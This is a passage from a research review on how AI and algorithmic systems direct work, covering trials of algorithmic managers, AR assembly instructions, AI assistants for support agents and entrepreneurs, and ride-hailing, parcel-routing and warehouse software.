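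|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46% | 29 cents | – |
| Human with AI recommendation | 31% | 26 cents | no detected change |
| Rule-based AI | 1% | 18 cents | no detected change |
| AI trained on ratings of recorded games | 1% | 11 cents | lower |

The rule-based AI cut pay by about 40%, and players reported no clear loss of motivation or fairness. Players felt unfairly treated when a human manager rated them lower than they had rated themselves, but the same gap affected their sense of fairness less when the rating came from the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues think people are less likely to take a machine's judgement as a sign of disrespect, and they worry that employers could use this to underpay workers without provoking protest.

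The contrast between the two AIs is weaker than it looks in the table. The estimated effect on motivation was −0.07 for the rule-based AI and −0.14 for the other, but their uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so the data can't show at what point a pay cut starts to matter. The session also lasted only about 40 minutes, and players couldn't talk to one another or complain together. When the same people do similar work for less money, the employer's costs fall but output per hour does not rise.

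Evaluation by software can change what workers put their effort into. In an online experiment with a real work task, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) found in *When an AI Judges Your Work* that people produced more when they knew an AI would evaluate them, but the quality was lower for a given quantity. This would follow from Holmström and Milgrom's argument if workers expect an AI to count output more reliably than it recognises good work.

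Algorithmic management may also make people less inclined to help other workers. Christoph Fuchs reports this effect across five pre-registered studies and says it occurred because people came to see others more as objects. In one experiment, workers wrote marketing slogans and then could advise other people on writing them. Those managed by an algorithm offered about 20% less advice, and their advice was worse, but their slogans were about as good as everyone else's.

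Researchers have not settled whether a machine motivates people more or less than a human manager. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, by Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, varied whether a human or an algorithm controlled participants in an online task, and how strictly. Human control improved performance but algorithmic control did not, and stricter control did no detectable harm. Dong and colleagues cite Schlund and Zitek (2024) among the studies suggesting that AI management can reduce motivation and engagement. Margalit and Raviv (2024) compared human and algorithmic managers in an online labour market, and Ferreira and Cermeño León cite their experiment among those showing that weaker human discretion can reduce performance.

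*Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence* (Qin, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment in which employees considered an AI's evaluations fairer and more accurate than the average human manager's. *Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) found no significant difference between human and AI management in the performance, motivation, sense of fairness or commitment of 504 online workers.

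*The Effect of Algorithmic Management on Work Performance* (2023), the registered plan for an experiment with online workers, gives one reason to expect small effects. If pay and the task mostly determine how people work, it matters little who manages them. That seems likely for someone doing a short job for a stranger, but less so for someone who sees the same supervisor every morning.

### Why the results differ

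The Alibaba and Peru results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. The Alibaba experiment changed the apparent source of the pickers' work but kept the work equivalent, while the Peruvian one changed the work and gave it to both groups of analysts in a spreadsheet. A firm that installs assignment software usually changes both the work and its apparent source, so its result would combine a response like the pickers' with the gain or loss from the new assignments.

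The gain or loss from replacing a manager with software depends on how much it matters who does each job. Almost any picker can collect almost any list of 20 items, so handing lists out in turn loses little. A complex legal case may take one analyst much longer than another, and an algorithm that treats analysts as interchangeable will make serious mistakes. Much of the work people imagine for a superhuman advisor, such as setting up production lines or repairing machines, is closer to the legal cases.

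Fairness may also conflict with good matching. The Alibaba pickers worked faster when the process looked impartial, but matching people to jobs means treating them differently, and the best analyst may end up with all the worst cases. In Peru the algorithm evened out workloads, yet it did no better in teams where workloads were more unequal. Teams whose managers distributed cases most unevenly finished more of them on time, though managers were not randomly assigned to teams, so other differences could explain this. An advisor that matched people well might therefore lose some of the goodwill workers give a seemingly neutral machine, unless it could explain its choices.

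The length of an experiment also affects what it can detect. In Peru, the gap between the groups widened over several months and was greatest around the turn of the year, so a 15-day trial would have missed most of it. At Alibaba, the higher speed lasted through the experiment, but pickers might slow down again after a few months, or discover that the machine's lists are no easier than those from a person.

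Experienced and new workers may also need different managers. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (2021), which draws on a field experiment, recommends that companies use AI to give performance feedback to veteran employees and have human managers give it to novices. If that holds more widely, it counts against using AI to coach untrained workers, who have the most to learn from it.

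### Could a better-informed advisor avoid the loss in Peru?

A more capable system could probably avoid most of the loss, and some of the improvement wouldn't require superhuman ability. The agency already knew how long each analyst had worked in the field, so an ordinary program could have given experienced analysts more of the complex cases. It could also have waited until new analysts started work before assigning them cases, and moved cases when somebody fell behind. Ferreira and Cermeño León suggest that a system that learned from analysts' performance might reduce the loss.

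An AI advisor that read every draft would have much of the information the team leaders had. Legal analysis leaves a written record, so a capable AI could assess each analyst's writing and grasp of earlier decisions directly, perhaps better than a manager supervising a dozen people. It could assess analysts' reliability under pressure from their work before past deadlines. Physical work leaves much less in writing, so the same advisor would need cameras or other sensors to gather as much information.

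Some information would still have to come from the workers. An analyst who expects to be given another case if she shares what she knows has as little reason to share it as a picker who knows a faster method. Watching her more closely may also change how she works, just as participants in the experiment by Almog and colleagues worked differently when they knew that an AI would judge them.

Letting people challenge the software is another way to learn what they know. A study in *MIS Quarterly* (2026), by Jason Thatcher and four co-authors, analysed weeks of public debate over Wikipedia's 2010 approval of ClueBot, a program that automatically removes vandalism. At the time it caught about 70% of harmful edits. *The rise of the bot boss* (Leeds School of Business, 2026) recounts that contributors objected to the program's mistakes and its authority over their work. They could not change the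 program, but they could appeal to a committee, which went back to the developers. The developers refined the rules, limited what the program could do and set up a formal way to contest its decisions. Its error rate fell over time. This is a case history with no comparison group, and its subjects were volunteers in an unusually open organisation. Still, the objections gave the developers information about errors that the program had not detected.

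Even perfect knowledge of the analysts might add little beyond recovering the loss. Under the managers, complex cases made up about half of the total and finished on time less often than simple ones, by less than 5 percentage points. If better matching removed that difference, on-time completion would rise by only about 2 points, from 44% to 46%. An advisor could gain more by finding matches that also help with simple cases, or by drafting the documents itself, but gains from drafting would not come from directing people.

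## Trials of step-by-step instruction and advice

In Peru, the software chose which case an analyst worked on, but not how she did the work. In other trials, workers are told how to do the job. These trials come close to testing Shulman's untrained worker with a headset, and Davidson and Hadshar's assumption that coaching could bring ordinary workers near the level of the best. If guidance can replace experience, a novice with guidance should work about as fast as an expert without it, and make about as few errors.

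Something similar happened in one office job. In physical work, guidance helps people most on their first attempts at a task and can slow them down once they know it. In open-ended work, the people with the most to learn have sometimes gained the least from advice.

### Assembly instructions on the workbench

Researchers have tested several ways of showing instructions where the work happens. A projector above the bench can mark the next part and show where it goes, or augmented-reality (AR) glasses can overlay the same information on the worker's view. According to *Evaluating Digital Work Instructions with Augmented Reality versus Paper-based Documents* (2023), studies of such systems mostly measure how long the task takes, how many errors people make and how demanding the work feels.

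*Workload-Aware Systems and Interfaces for Cognitive Augmentation* (2020), a dissertation, describes a test in which twelve people assembled a product from paper instructions and from projected ones. They took 217 seconds on average with paper and 124 with the projector. They picked up the wrong part 27 times in all with paper and once with the projector. They fitted parts wrongly 11 times with paper and three times with the projector, but that difference could be chance because so few people took part. Recordings of brain activity suggested that the projector put less load on working memory for ten of the twelve.

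If everyone followed the projection, the 43% cut in time makes fr 0.43 in the formula 1/(1 − afr). Output per hour then rises by 75%, a large gain, but only compared with people reading paper instructions. Much of the 93 seconds saved was presumably time spent reading, looking back and forth and searching for the part. A worker who builds the same thing all day no longer spends that time, so a projector can't save it for her.

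Picking orders in a warehouse is much like choosing the right part from a set of bins, and here too people did better with projected instructions, in this case from a projector mounted on the picker's cart, than with a paper list.

Display quality also affects the results. *In-Situ Instructions Exceed Side-by-Side Instructions in Augmented Reality Assisted Assembly* (Blattgerste, Renner and colleagues, 2018) compared instructions shown on the parts themselves with instructions shown next to the work. Earlier studies had not favoured instructions on the parts, but on Microsoft's HoloLens glasses they led to fewer errors, faster work and a lower perceived load. Trials with older headsets may therefore understate what good ones can do.

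### Guidance for people who already know the task

Most of these tests last about an hour. In *Working with Augmented Reality?*, Funk, Bächler and colleagues (2017) studied projected instructions for 11 days on a car manufacturer's assembly line. The projections were useful while untrained workers were learning. With long-term use, though, continuous instructions lowered the performance of both experienced and inexperienced workers, and instructions that adapted to each worker's needs did better.

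A smaller experiment shows roughly how the benefit wears off. In *Integrative Object and Pose to Task Detection* (2020), ten people repeated the same task 20 times with an AR assistant and with text instructions alone. Their times stopped improving after about ten attempts with the assistant, compared with 14 with text. But their best time was 100 seconds with the assistant and 73 with text. People learned sooner with the assistant but ended up slower, perhaps because its extra features distracted them. The researchers estimated that it stopped being useful at 13 repetitions.

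That number comes from ten people and one simple task, so it would differ in other jobs. But the general pattern also appears in the studies reviewed in *Evaluating Digital Work Instructions with Augmented Reality versus Paper-based Documents*, which mostly conclude that such systems are useful for training new employees but not necessarily for the daily work of experienced ones.

The value of step-by-step guidance therefore depends on how often the task changes. Someone who repeats an assembly all day could pass the thirteenth repetition in the first hour, while a repair worker who sees a different fault each morning might keep benefiting for years. An advisor that constantly moved people to the most urgent job could also keep them dependent on its help and give them little chance to become fast at anything.

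Evidence from real repair work is more limited. *Industrial Augmented Reality* describes two AR systems for maintenance workers that researchers developed with three companies and evaluated for 14 months. The paper presents its lessons mainly as pitfalls for others who want to bring such systems into a factory, which suggests that good laboratory results don't transfer easily.

Giving guidance only when people need it is one way to avoid slowing them down. *TanCRAFT* (2026) tests an assembly aid that tracks the work and warns people when it predicts a mistake. The comparison groups received either no feedback or feedback only after a mistake.

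| Feedback | Average number of mistakes | Success rate | Perceived workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.90 | 45% | 3.63 |
| After a mistake | 1.95 | 50% | 3.20 |
| Before a likely mistake | 0.90 | 70% | 3.05 |

The early warnings reduced mistakes by about four-fifths and made people faster than they were without feedback. Each person received fewer than three warnings on average. Feedback after the fact more than halved the mistakes but hardly changed how many people succeeded, possibly because some mistakes are hard to undo. A fourth version gave feedback continuously. It led to the fewest mistakes and the same success rate as the early warnings, but people took longer and found the work more demanding.

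Of these trials, this one probably comes closest to testing a coach that watches the worker. Its results are encouraging, but three in ten attempts at a task that took a couple of minutes still failed.

### Suggested replies for customer-support agents

The best evidence that guidance can replace experience comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. Most of the agents were in the Philippines, and they answered technical questions from American small businesses. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, followed each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore its suggestions.

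Access to the assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15%. Chats had averaged 43 minutes and became about four minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of issues they resolved and customers' ratings hardly changed. Managers decided who got the assistant first, so the comparison wasn't randomised, but a small randomised pilot gave similar estimates.

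The gains went to the weaker agents. The fifth of agents with the lowest skill scores resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the top fifth resolved no more than before and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New agents started at about 1.8 issues per hour and reached 2.5 in two months with the assistant, compared with eight to ten months without it. By the fifth month, agents who had used it from the start were resolving more than three an hour.

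Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that the assistant passed on the methods of the best agents, whose conversations the developers had marked as examples for it to learn from. In support of this, weaker agents began to write more like the strongest ones. This explanation would also account for why the best agents gained nothing, since the assistant would mostly have been offering them their own methods. A superhuman advisor would not be limited in this way, because it could offer methods that no agent had found. The result is therefore a poor guide to what such an advisor could do for experts, though it is a better guide to how quickly novices can absorb what experts already know.

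Agents became 15% more productive overall while following only 38% of the suggestions on average. The fifth who followed the fewest in their first month gained about 10%, and the fifth who followed the most gained close to 25%. An agent who followed every suggestion would gain less than the roughly 50% that the formula used earlier gives if the time saved rises in proportion to adherence. Agents presumably ignored the worst suggestions, which would have slowed them down. Those who followed more may also have differed in other ways, such as working on problems that the assistant handled well.

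Agents saved about 10% of their time on the most common problems, 14% on moderately rare ones and 11% on the rarest. They already knew how to handle common problems such as password resets, and the assistant had seen few examples of the rarest ones. A more knowledgeable advisor should be able to help more with the rarest problems, but not with the common ones.

A later field experiment, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), gave an assistant to customer-service workers at Alibaba. Chats became shorter and ratings improved, but customers came back with a problem within three days about as often as before, so the assistant did not solve more of the underlying problems. It also disrupted the work of the top performers.

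### Whether people learn from the guidance

A worker who performs well only while the advisor is talking has not become an expert. For some purposes this doesn't matter, because the advisor will remain available, but it becomes a problem when the connection fails, when the job requires a reaction faster than speech, or when someone has to notice the advisor's mistake.

The support agents did learn something from the assistant. When it broke down for minutes or hours, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they had it. Those who had followed its suggestions closely improved, while those who had mostly ignored them did not. Outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

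Other experiments suggest the opposite. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, aleximas's running survey of the research, covers a trial in which Shen and Tamkin (2025) had 52 software engineers learn a new programming library. Those with AI help scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. Engineers who handed the whole task to the AI learned least, while those who asked it to explain the code kept up with the engineers who had no AI help.

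In another experiment in the same survey, Cruces and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem. Without AI, people with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less. With AI, the gap shrank to 0.14. The model helped participants while they used it, much as a calculator does, but most of the gap returned when everyone did a further exercise without AI.

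The difference may come from the amount of practice. A support agent sees how customers react to suggestions hundreds of times over several months, while an engineer in a single session has less reason to remember anything. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) also warn that some of novices' gains in experiments come from submitting the AI's text unchanged. That is automation, and it has no equivalent in physical work, where a welder, for example, still has to make the weld.

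One review found productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. On simple tasks, novices tend to gain the most, but the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. Over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so the literature as a whole probably overstates how much advice would narrow the gap between novices and experienced workers in most jobs.

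### Business advice in Kenya

Running a small business is less well defined than most work. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues report a trial of AI advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs. In 2023 they gave 322 of 640 business owners, chosen at random, access through WhatsApp to an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The owners sold food and clothes, farmed, or offered services such as phone and computer work. One coffee vendor asked how to politely refuse credit to customers who didn't pay. The owner of a small eating house had already put up posters and wanted more customers.

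On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But owners who had performed below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse with it, and those above the median may have done over 15% better. The evidence is stronger for the loss (p = 0.02) than for the gain (p = 0.09), after correcting for testing several effects at once. The trial followed the owners for about three months after they got access, so it would have missed benefits that took longer to appear.

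Set beside the other trials, the Kenyan result has the opposite pattern:

| Trial | Effect on weaker or less educated participants | Effect on stronger or more educated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 36% more issues resolved per hour | No increase, slightly lower quality |
| Business problem in Argentina | Score up by 1.24 standard deviations | Score up by 0.83 standard deviations |
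| Businesses in Kenya | Nearly 10% worse | Perhaps 15% better |

Strong and weak owners asked about similar things and got similar answers, but they differed in which advice they put into practice. Otis and colleagues illustrate this with two suggestions a gaming business might receive. Cutting prices is easy advice to follow but can lose money. Renting out new gaming accessories may raise profits, but an owner has to recognise that it suits her customers. A shopkeeper who picks the wrong idea from a list of ten plausible ones can damage the business, whereas most suggestions in customer support are harmless even when they don't help much.

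The assistant also had no information about the shop, the street or the accounts beyond what the owners typed. These details often determine whether lowering a price is a good idea. A better-informed advisor could have given one suggestion that suited the business, instead of a mixture that the owner had to sort through.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that combined open-ended advice with physical work in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone on five tasks in four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but not language models. The rest could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind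 and OpenAI. Participants were given goals but no procedures, and had to work out which materials to use.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

Too few people finished for the trial to measure the size of the effect with much precision. The results are compatible with models cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. The researchers also combined all five tasks in an analysis they designed afterwards. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62), which is still far from turning beginners into professionals.

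People with models did get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of them completed the step. On one of the more routine tasks, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also finished that task about six days sooner.

The transcripts give some idea of what went wrong. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for the routine task, but often recommended the wrong materials for a harder task that required choosing them to suit a particular goal. Participants with models first requested materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as everyone else's. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think less of the models' help, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped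 them.

The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones make fewer mistakes of this kind, which should help with choosing materials. The effect on the rest of the work is less clear, because participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model.

### Where advice is lost

The benefit of a capable advisor can disappear at several points before a job is finished. The trials suggest that an advisor able to watch the worker would prevent some of these losses but only reduce others.

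The first loss occurs when a person doesn't ask, or asks the wrong thing. A beginner may not mention the temperature because she doesn't know it matters. Of the laboratory participants who had models, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. Heavier users of the models were no more likely to succeed at the routine task. Hong and colleagues suggest that getting good answers requires more skill than the four hours of training had taught. An advisor that watches the work could remove most of this problem. The customer-support assistant already did this in a small way by following the chat and making suggestions without waiting for a question.

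Answers can also be hard to understand. A novice has to work out which parts and movements written instructions refer to, whereas a projector can mark the part on the bench. This is probably why picking up the wrong part almost disappeared in the projector trial. Other knowledge is harder to put into words, such as how a healthy sample looks or how firmly to press. Demonstration conveys it better than text, which may explain the popularity of YouTube in the laboratory. An advisor using smart glasses could show the worker a movement from her own point of view, but she would still have to try it to learn how it feels.

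Choosing among suggestions caused the most harm in Kenya. An advisor that had information about the business and gave one instruction at a time would spare people that choice, as long as its instructions were right. If some were wrong, the only safeguard left would be the worker's judgement, and novices have little. Bad advice can mislead experts too. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), which aleximas also describes, consultants using GPT-4 did 19 percentage points worse than others on tasks beyond the model's ability. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. A superhuman advisor could reduce this loss mainly by being right more often and by indicating when its advice was uncertain, but not just by watching people work.

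Manual skill is the clearest case of something that needs practice. In the laboratory, everyone first had to pass a test of measuring small amounts of liquid accurately. So many failed at the start that the organisers added an easier standard on the second day to let people move on, even though everyone in the model group could have asked for an excellent description of the technique. A coach could still speed up practice by correcting each attempt. The AR experiment gives a rough idea of how much, since people's times levelled off after 10 repetitions with the assistant, compared with 14 without it. A similar saving would be valuable for a skill that takes months to learn, but most of those months would still be needed.

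Finally, people often don't notice their own mistakes. Someone who doesn't know she has fitted a part backwards has no reason to ask for help, and every later step builds on the error. *TanCRAFT*'s early warnings suggest that a watching advisor can prevent many of these mistakes, at least when they are visible. A loose connection inside a housing or a contaminated sample may look normal for days. To catch such faults, the advisor would need instruments as well as a camera, or a worker with enough experience to sense that something was wrong.

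These losses multiply. As an illustration, suppose a novice has an 80% chance of success at each of asking, understanding, choosing, carrying out the movement and noticing errors. She would then complete about a third of jobs successfully (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If an advisor watching her made asking, choosing and noticing perfect, her success rate would nearly double to 64%. But if she could carry out the movement only half the time, her success rate could not exceed 50%, however good the advice, until she had practised or the advisor had found an easier way to do the job.

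## Operating records of dispatch, routing and picking systems

Software that directs many people can save time without making any of them better at their tasks, because it can change who does which job and in what order. Ride-hailing companies, parcel carriers and warehouses have used such software for years, and several companies have published the results of improving it. When a ride-hailing company replaced a good program with a better one, it typically gained about 1%. Comparisons with older ways of working show much larger differences, but better planning explains only part of them.

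### Matching drivers with riders

Suppose two people request a ride at almost the same moment and two drivers are free. Driver A is 2 minutes from rider 1 and 3 minutes from rider 2. Driver B is 3 minutes from rider 1 and 9 minutes from rider 2.

If the software matches the nearest pair first, it sends driver A to rider 1, 2 minutes away. Driver B must then drive 9 minutes to rider 2, so the two pickups take 11 minutes. If A goes to rider 2 and B to rider 1, each drives for 3 minutes and the total is 6.

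The software can find the better solution only if it has both requests before it decides. For this reason Lyft collects requests for a few seconds and then matches the whole batch, as Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*. The software gives every possible pair of rider i and driver j a weight w_ij, which is higher for a better match. It sets a_ij to 1 if it makes the match and to 0 if it doesn't, and it looks for the choice that maximises

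Σ w_ij a_ij

while giving each rider at most one driver and each driver at most one rider. Ten riders and ten drivers can pair up in about 3.6 million ways, but a procedure from the 1950s called the Hungarian method finds the best one without trying them all.

Collecting requests for longer before matching them with drivers gives the software more requests to choose among, but riders wait longer to learn who is coming. Matching matters most when few drivers are free, because the nearest one may be far away and the long drive to the pickup leaves even fewer drivers free for the next request.

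The weights can also reflect where a trip will leave the driver. Lyft's software estimates what an average driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours, a value called V. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. earns $300 and another earns $150, V is $225. The weight of a trip is its fare plus the change in V, adjusted for delay and for the chance that somebody cancels.

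Suppose a driver's present location is worth $120 and two trips each pay $20. A trip to a district where V is $100 has a weight of 0 (20 + 100 − 120), while a trip to a district where V is $130 has a weight of 30. The software ranks the second trip higher although the fares are the same, and over many matches this moves drivers towards places where they will soon be needed. It also revises V throughout the day by comparing each estimate with the fare and the value of the driver's next location. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system uses the results of its decisions to improve later ones.

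### What better matching added at DiDi and Lyft

Lyft and DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, tested new matching software by switching whole cities back and forth between the old and new versions and comparing the periods. Giving the new software to half of the drivers isn't a proper test, because all the drivers share the same streets and riders, so a change in where one half goes also affects the other half.

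*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports a two-week test in five cities outside China, in which DiDi switched between its old and new dispatch software every three hours. The old software did not account for where a trip would leave the driver.

| City size | Change in drivers' total income | Change in the share of requests that ended in a completed trip |
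|---|---|---|
| Large | +1.98% | +0.26% |
| Large | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| Medium | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| Small | −0.74% | −0.82% |
| Small | +0.15% | −1.10% |

Income rose by 1.34% on average, weighted by the number of requests. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues report no margins of error, so the losses in the small cities could be due to chance. But they plausibly attribute the weaker results there to having few cars and riders, which usually makes sending the nearest driver the best choice anyway.

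Lyft ran its test in 2021 in all the cities it served. The share of requests for which it couldn't find a driver fell by 13%, riders cancelled 3% less often, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. The 13% fall is relative, so if 5% of requests had gone unserved before, 4.35% would go unserved afterwards. Lyft estimated that the change added millions of rides and over $30 million in revenue a year. Since Lyft provides hundreds of millions of rides a year, the additional rides are an increase of around 1%, about the same as at DiDi.

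The two tests may err in different directions. Lyft found that a city took two to three hours to settle after each switch, because the software could only move drivers by giving them trips. It used periods of more than four hours and discarded the data around each switch. DiDi's three-hour periods would have ended at about the time the full effect appeared, so its estimate may be too low. After DiDi introduced the software fully in one city, a comparison with several control groups showed a 5.3% improvement in an important measure. But this was only one city, chosen after the tests had gone well, and other changes there could have contributed.

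Lyft's estimate may be high for normal times, because the company ran the test while drivers were scarce during the recovery from the pandemic. Employees of Lyft and DiDi wrote most of the evaluations of their companies' software. Even so, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts DiDi's reliably measured gains at about 1%, which were small because the old software was already strong.

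### Why Uber's drivers were busier than taxi drivers

The differences were much larger when ride-hailing software competed with taxis that relied on radio dispatch and street hails. *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business* (Cramer and Krueger, 2016) compared the utilisation of taxis with that of UberX, Uber's standard service, in five American cities. Utilisation was the share of either drivers' working time or the distance they drove that was with a paying passenger.

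| City | Measured by | Taxis | UberX | UberX higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | time | 32% | 46% | 44% |
| San Francisco | time | 39% | 54% | 41% |
| New York | time | 50% | 51% | 3.5% |
| Los Angeles | distance | 41% | 64% | 58% |
| Seattle | distance | 39% | 55% | 41% |

On average, UberX utilisation was 30% higher than taxi utilisation by time and 50% higher by distance. The taxi data are mostly from 2013, and the Uber data are from 2014 and 2015. Uber's staff supplied the figures for Uber, and Krueger disclosed that he had earlier co-written a paper that the company commissioned.

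Some of Uber's advantage probably came from making taxis less busy. In Seattle, taxi utilisation fell from 45.7% in 2013 to 32.6% in 2014, perhaps because Uber was taking passengers. Cramer and Krueger compared UberX with the average of these two taxi figures, but UberX was only about 21% ahead of the 2013 figure alone.

They suggest four reasons for the rest of the difference. Uber matched drivers with passengers more efficiently, and it had more cars on the road than the largest taxi company. Taxi rules often stopped drivers from picking anyone up outside the area that licensed them, so a driver who took someone to the next town might have to return empty. Uber's drivers could also choose when to work, and higher fares encouraged them to drive at busy times. The length of taxi drivers' shifts doesn't seem to explain the gap, because UberX drivers who worked at least seven hours were as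 busy as the rest.

The number of cars could matter a good deal even with identical software. If cars are spread at random over a city, the average distance to the nearest one is inversely proportional to the square root of their density, so doubling the fleet would cut that distance by about 29% (1 − 1/√2).

Cramer and Krueger cite a simulation of New York City's taxi market that gives some idea of how much matching alone contributed. Drivers in the simulation knew where to find the closest passenger, which reduced their search time by 9.3%. If searching takes half of a driver's working time, the formula 1/(1 − afr) gives a gain of 4.9% with full adherence (a = 1, f = 0.5, r = 0.093). This is close to the actual difference between taxis and UberX in New York, which was 3.5% or 5.3% depending on how Cramer and Krueger averaged the drivers.

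It would explain little of the difference in Boston or San Francisco, although matching may help more in cities where people are more spread out and street hailing works less well. The comparison with taxis can't show how much more. Later tests at DiDi and Lyft isolate the effect of software better, but they compare one version of the software with another, so they don't show what the first app added either.

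### Telling one driver where to look

Software can help taxi drivers without dispatching them. In *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022) studied an application that predicted demand in Yokohama, Japan, and suggested streets where a driver was likely to find a customer. Ride-hailing apps such as Uber were not allowed there at the time. Drivers spent 58% of their working time searching for customers, so their utilisation was about 42%, within the range of the American taxis several years earlier.

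The developer gave the AI application to about 500 drivers for most of December 2019. Drivers could use it whenever they liked, and they had it on during only 5% of their searches for customers. Those searches averaged 15.6 minutes, compared with 11.7 for the rest, because drivers turned to the AI when customers were hard to find. Kanazawa and colleagues therefore compared the same driver's searches with and without it, adjusting for the district and for demand in each hour of each day.

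With this adjustment, the AI shortened searches by 5.1% (margin of error about 1% to 9%). Drivers tended to turn the AI on sooner after dropping someone off in an unfamiliar district, and an estimate based on this pattern was 4.7%.

The third of drivers who had been slowest at finding customers saved 7.4%, the middle third 6.1% and the best third almost nothing. The best drivers followed the advice about as often as the weaker drivers, taking about 64% of the suggested routes compared with about 62%. The best drivers probably already knew most of what they could learn from the forecast, much like the best customer-support agents.

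Drivers spend 58% of their time searching, so cutting search time by 5.1% raises rides per hour by only about 3% (1/(1 − 0.58 × 0.051) ≈ 1.03). The gain would be about 4.5% for the slowest third. Average fares didn't change noticeably, so drivers weren't simply finding shorter trips.

The gain to the whole city could be even smaller. A driver who reaches a customer first may just be taking another driver's fare, and if all drivers used the same forecast, they might crowd into the same streets. Kanazawa and colleagues raise this concern but could not test it because so few drivers used the AI. Quicker pickups might attract more customers, though. A system that directed every taxi could at least send drivers to different streets, unlike a forecast made for one driver at a time.

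### Shorter routes for vans and pickers

Parcel delivery is a different planning problem, because the firm knows most of the day's stops before the driver leaves. UPS's routing software, ORION, plans the order in which each of the company's 55,000 American drivers should make their stops, typically 140 to 160 per driver. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017) describe the system in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*. They all worked for UPS, and the savings they report are company claims rather than results of an independent trial.

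UPS's first attempt failed, even though the software's routes were cheaper on paper. The order of stops changed from day to day and took no account of how loaders had arranged the van, so drivers spent longer looking for parcels. The software also scheduled deliveries to businesses late in the day, when the driver was supposed to be collecting parcels there. The map also showed some customers in the wrong place.

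UPS then limited how far the software could move a customer up or down the usual order, and added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets. It also bought a commercial map and corrected it with data from the drivers' handheld computers and from GPS devices in the vans. Even then, staff needed an average of six days to prepare one route. At that rate, 55,000 routes would take 330,000 working days.

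Holland and colleagues put the cost of ORION, UPS's routing program, at more than $295 million and the expected saving at $300–400 million a year. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, reports that UPS had saved more than $320 million by the end of 2015. UPS says the system has saved about 10 million gallons of fuel and 100 million miles a year, or around seven miles per driver per working day. According to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, a UPS manager valued one mile per driver per day at $50 million a year, which would make seven miles worth about $350 million. The figures are consistent, but they all come from UPS.

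The same manager valued a minute of each driver's day at $14.6 million a year. If the whole saving came from drivers' time, it would amount to 20 to 27 minutes per driver in an eight- or nine-hour day, or about 4% to 6%. The time saved is presumably less, since some of the money came from fuel and vehicles. The saving is valuable to UPS because the company is so large, but an ordinary driver doesn't deliver vastly more parcels.

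Warehouses plan walking in much the same way, but they also choose which orders to collect on the same trip, which is called batching. *Order batching using an approximation for the distance travelled by pickers* (2018) treats batching as a way to reduce the total distance that pickers walk, and plans each picker's route once the groups are fixed. *On picking operations in e-commerce warehouses* (2024) describes a system in which a picker pushes a cart with a separate bin for each order, so she can sort the items as she collects them.

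The way orders are grouped can determine whether a cart saves a picker any walking. Suppose there are four orders of one item each, with two of the items 50 metres to the left of the packing station and two 50 metres to the right. A picker who collects them one at a time walks 400 metres. With a cart that holds two orders, she still walks 400 metres if each trip combines an item on the left with one on the right. If she collects both items on the left in one trip and both on the right in the other, she walks 200 metres.

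Case studies of individual warehouses have reported reductions of about 40% in walking distance and more than half in picking time, though the second figure is relative to collecting every order separately. A warehouse that already groups its orders well would save less. If a picker spends half her time walking, 40% less walking would raise her output by 25%, provided she kept the same pace at the shelves.

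### Coordination, individual speed and harder work

In the example with two drivers and two riders, the whole gain comes from coordination, since nobody drives faster. Driver A travels 3 minutes instead of 2, while driver B travels 3 instead of 9. If A could see only his own options, the instruction would look like a mistake, and he might refuse it. A coach advising only A would never need to ask him to take the longer trip.

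The systems differ in how much of their gain depends on directing many people together:

| Source of gain | Example | Does it depend on directing many people together? |
|---|---|---|
| Better matching | Sending driver A to the farther rider | Yes |
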